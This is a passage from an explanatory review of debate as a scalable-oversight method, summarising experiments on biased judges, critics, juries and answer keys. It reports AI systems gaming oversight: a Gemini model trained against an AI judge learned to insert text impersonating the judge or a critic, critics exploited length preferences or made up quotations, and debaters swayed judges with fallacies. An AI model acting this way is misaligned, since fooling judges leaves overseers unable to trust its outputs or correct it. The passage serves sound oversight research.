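If a judge has a systematic bias, a debater can gain by appealing to it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 68 AI-written debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which makes early information weigh too heavily. These techniques shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

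The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and backfired with none, so untested tricks would probably have less effect. But training a debater to win would also select for tricks that work. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The stories may explain part of that difference, because only two of the four used each order.

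To study debate training, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and the model earned a reward if the judge accepted it. The model soon learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

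In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy didn't collapse.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain is only two points, but the stability matters more, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. The debate training used no answer key, so this is evidence that debate can reduce the need for labels.

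Debate worked only when the critic's length was limited. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution.

Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to train a critic to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The critic made slow progress, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. So a critic may be able to recognise a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge. In the running example, if the judge shares the labellers' misconception, a debater that can cite the Japanese guidelines will win more often by leaving them out.

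### Critics that miss the same flaw

Debate also fails if neither debater notices the error. Suppose an overseer of type B judges the 1,000 items in the running example, and another overseer objects whenever it disagrees. An overseer of type A would object to about 112 of B's 118 errors, but a second overseer of type B would object to only about 18, none of them on the mislabelled items. Developers often use the same model for both debaters, which makes the second case more likely.

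Assigning the debaters opposite sides guarantees that one will argue for the right answer. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue most persuasively for what they believe. This helps the correct side when the model knows the right answer, but a model that shares the labellers' misconception will probably argue more persuasively for it.

Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose whether to agree. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the stronger model playing both debaters. In three pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points over a setup with only the debater that proposed the answer. In the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the critic was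 wrong, it had usually accepted a bad answer. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges also did less checking of their own. For one judge, the share of correct verdicts that involved any independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

In the three successful pairings in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. A commenter objected that F1 favours whichever method makes the judge's verdicts more evenly divided, but that can't fully explain the improvement.

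In *VeRA* (2026), a single GPT-5.2 judge accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers per run, while a debate system accepted 3.0. But debate can take a lot of computation. This system used up to 25 model calls per answer, which may explain some of the gain.

When the judge is very weak, having the models cooperate may work better than having them debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse.

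Researchers also use "debate" for group discussions in which several models exchange answers and then vote, with no separate judge. These discussions can create shared errors. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round, so the votes could not be used to identify which decisions to doubt. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also found that discussion consistently made groups more likely to agree on a wrong answer. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) attributed 65 of the 100 failures it examined to models reinforcing one another's mistakes.

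### Who checks the answer key?

To find out whether debate works, researchers must know whether the judge reached the right answer. One approach is sandwiching, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts use an AI system to do a task that they couldn't do reliably alone. Experts take part only at the end, to score the results. The name refers to the AI system's position between the two groups.

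Sandwiching tests whether a method can bring non-experts up to the experts' standard. Attempts to help human judges in this way have not always produced gains. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which judges received extra assistance, including AI-written research guidelines in the second. These judges did no better overall than people who only consulted a model, and experts considered many of the guidelines unhelpful.

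Sandwiching can't reveal a mistake that the experts share. The debate experiments above have a similar limit because they score verdicts against answer keys, test programs or solutions written in advance, so they provide little evidence about questions where the key would be wrong.

In the running example, suppose a judge starts with the same verdicts as the reference labels, and debate then corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes without changing anything else:

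| | True accuracy | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 90% | 100% |
| After debate | 96% | 94% |

A developer who trusted the labels would conclude that debate had made the judge worse.

Debate has one advantage over a bare vote, which is that it produces reasons people can check. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the transcripts exposed mismatches between the instructions and the tests used to grade answers. The researchers audited these mismatches and built a corrected version of the benchmark. Debate can therefore expose a faulty answer key if a debater notices the fault and someone is willing to question the key.

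Defenders of debate acknowledge that it needs a reliable judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how debate training might support the claim that an AI system is honest. A summary of the sketch lists "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that funds work on debate, calls systematic human error "a major problem". It asks whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit such errors, but nobody has yet shown how. The institute's research agenda, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, treats theoretical guarantees as one kind of evidence to combine with tests of models' behaviour and studies of human judges.

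Another proposal is to replace the single judge with a varied jury. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of seven AI judges, which read each debate and then discussed it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels mixed different models and personas. When all seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The researchers had given some judges on every panel the correct belief about the topic, so these results don't show how accurate a jury would be if all its members began with the same misconception.
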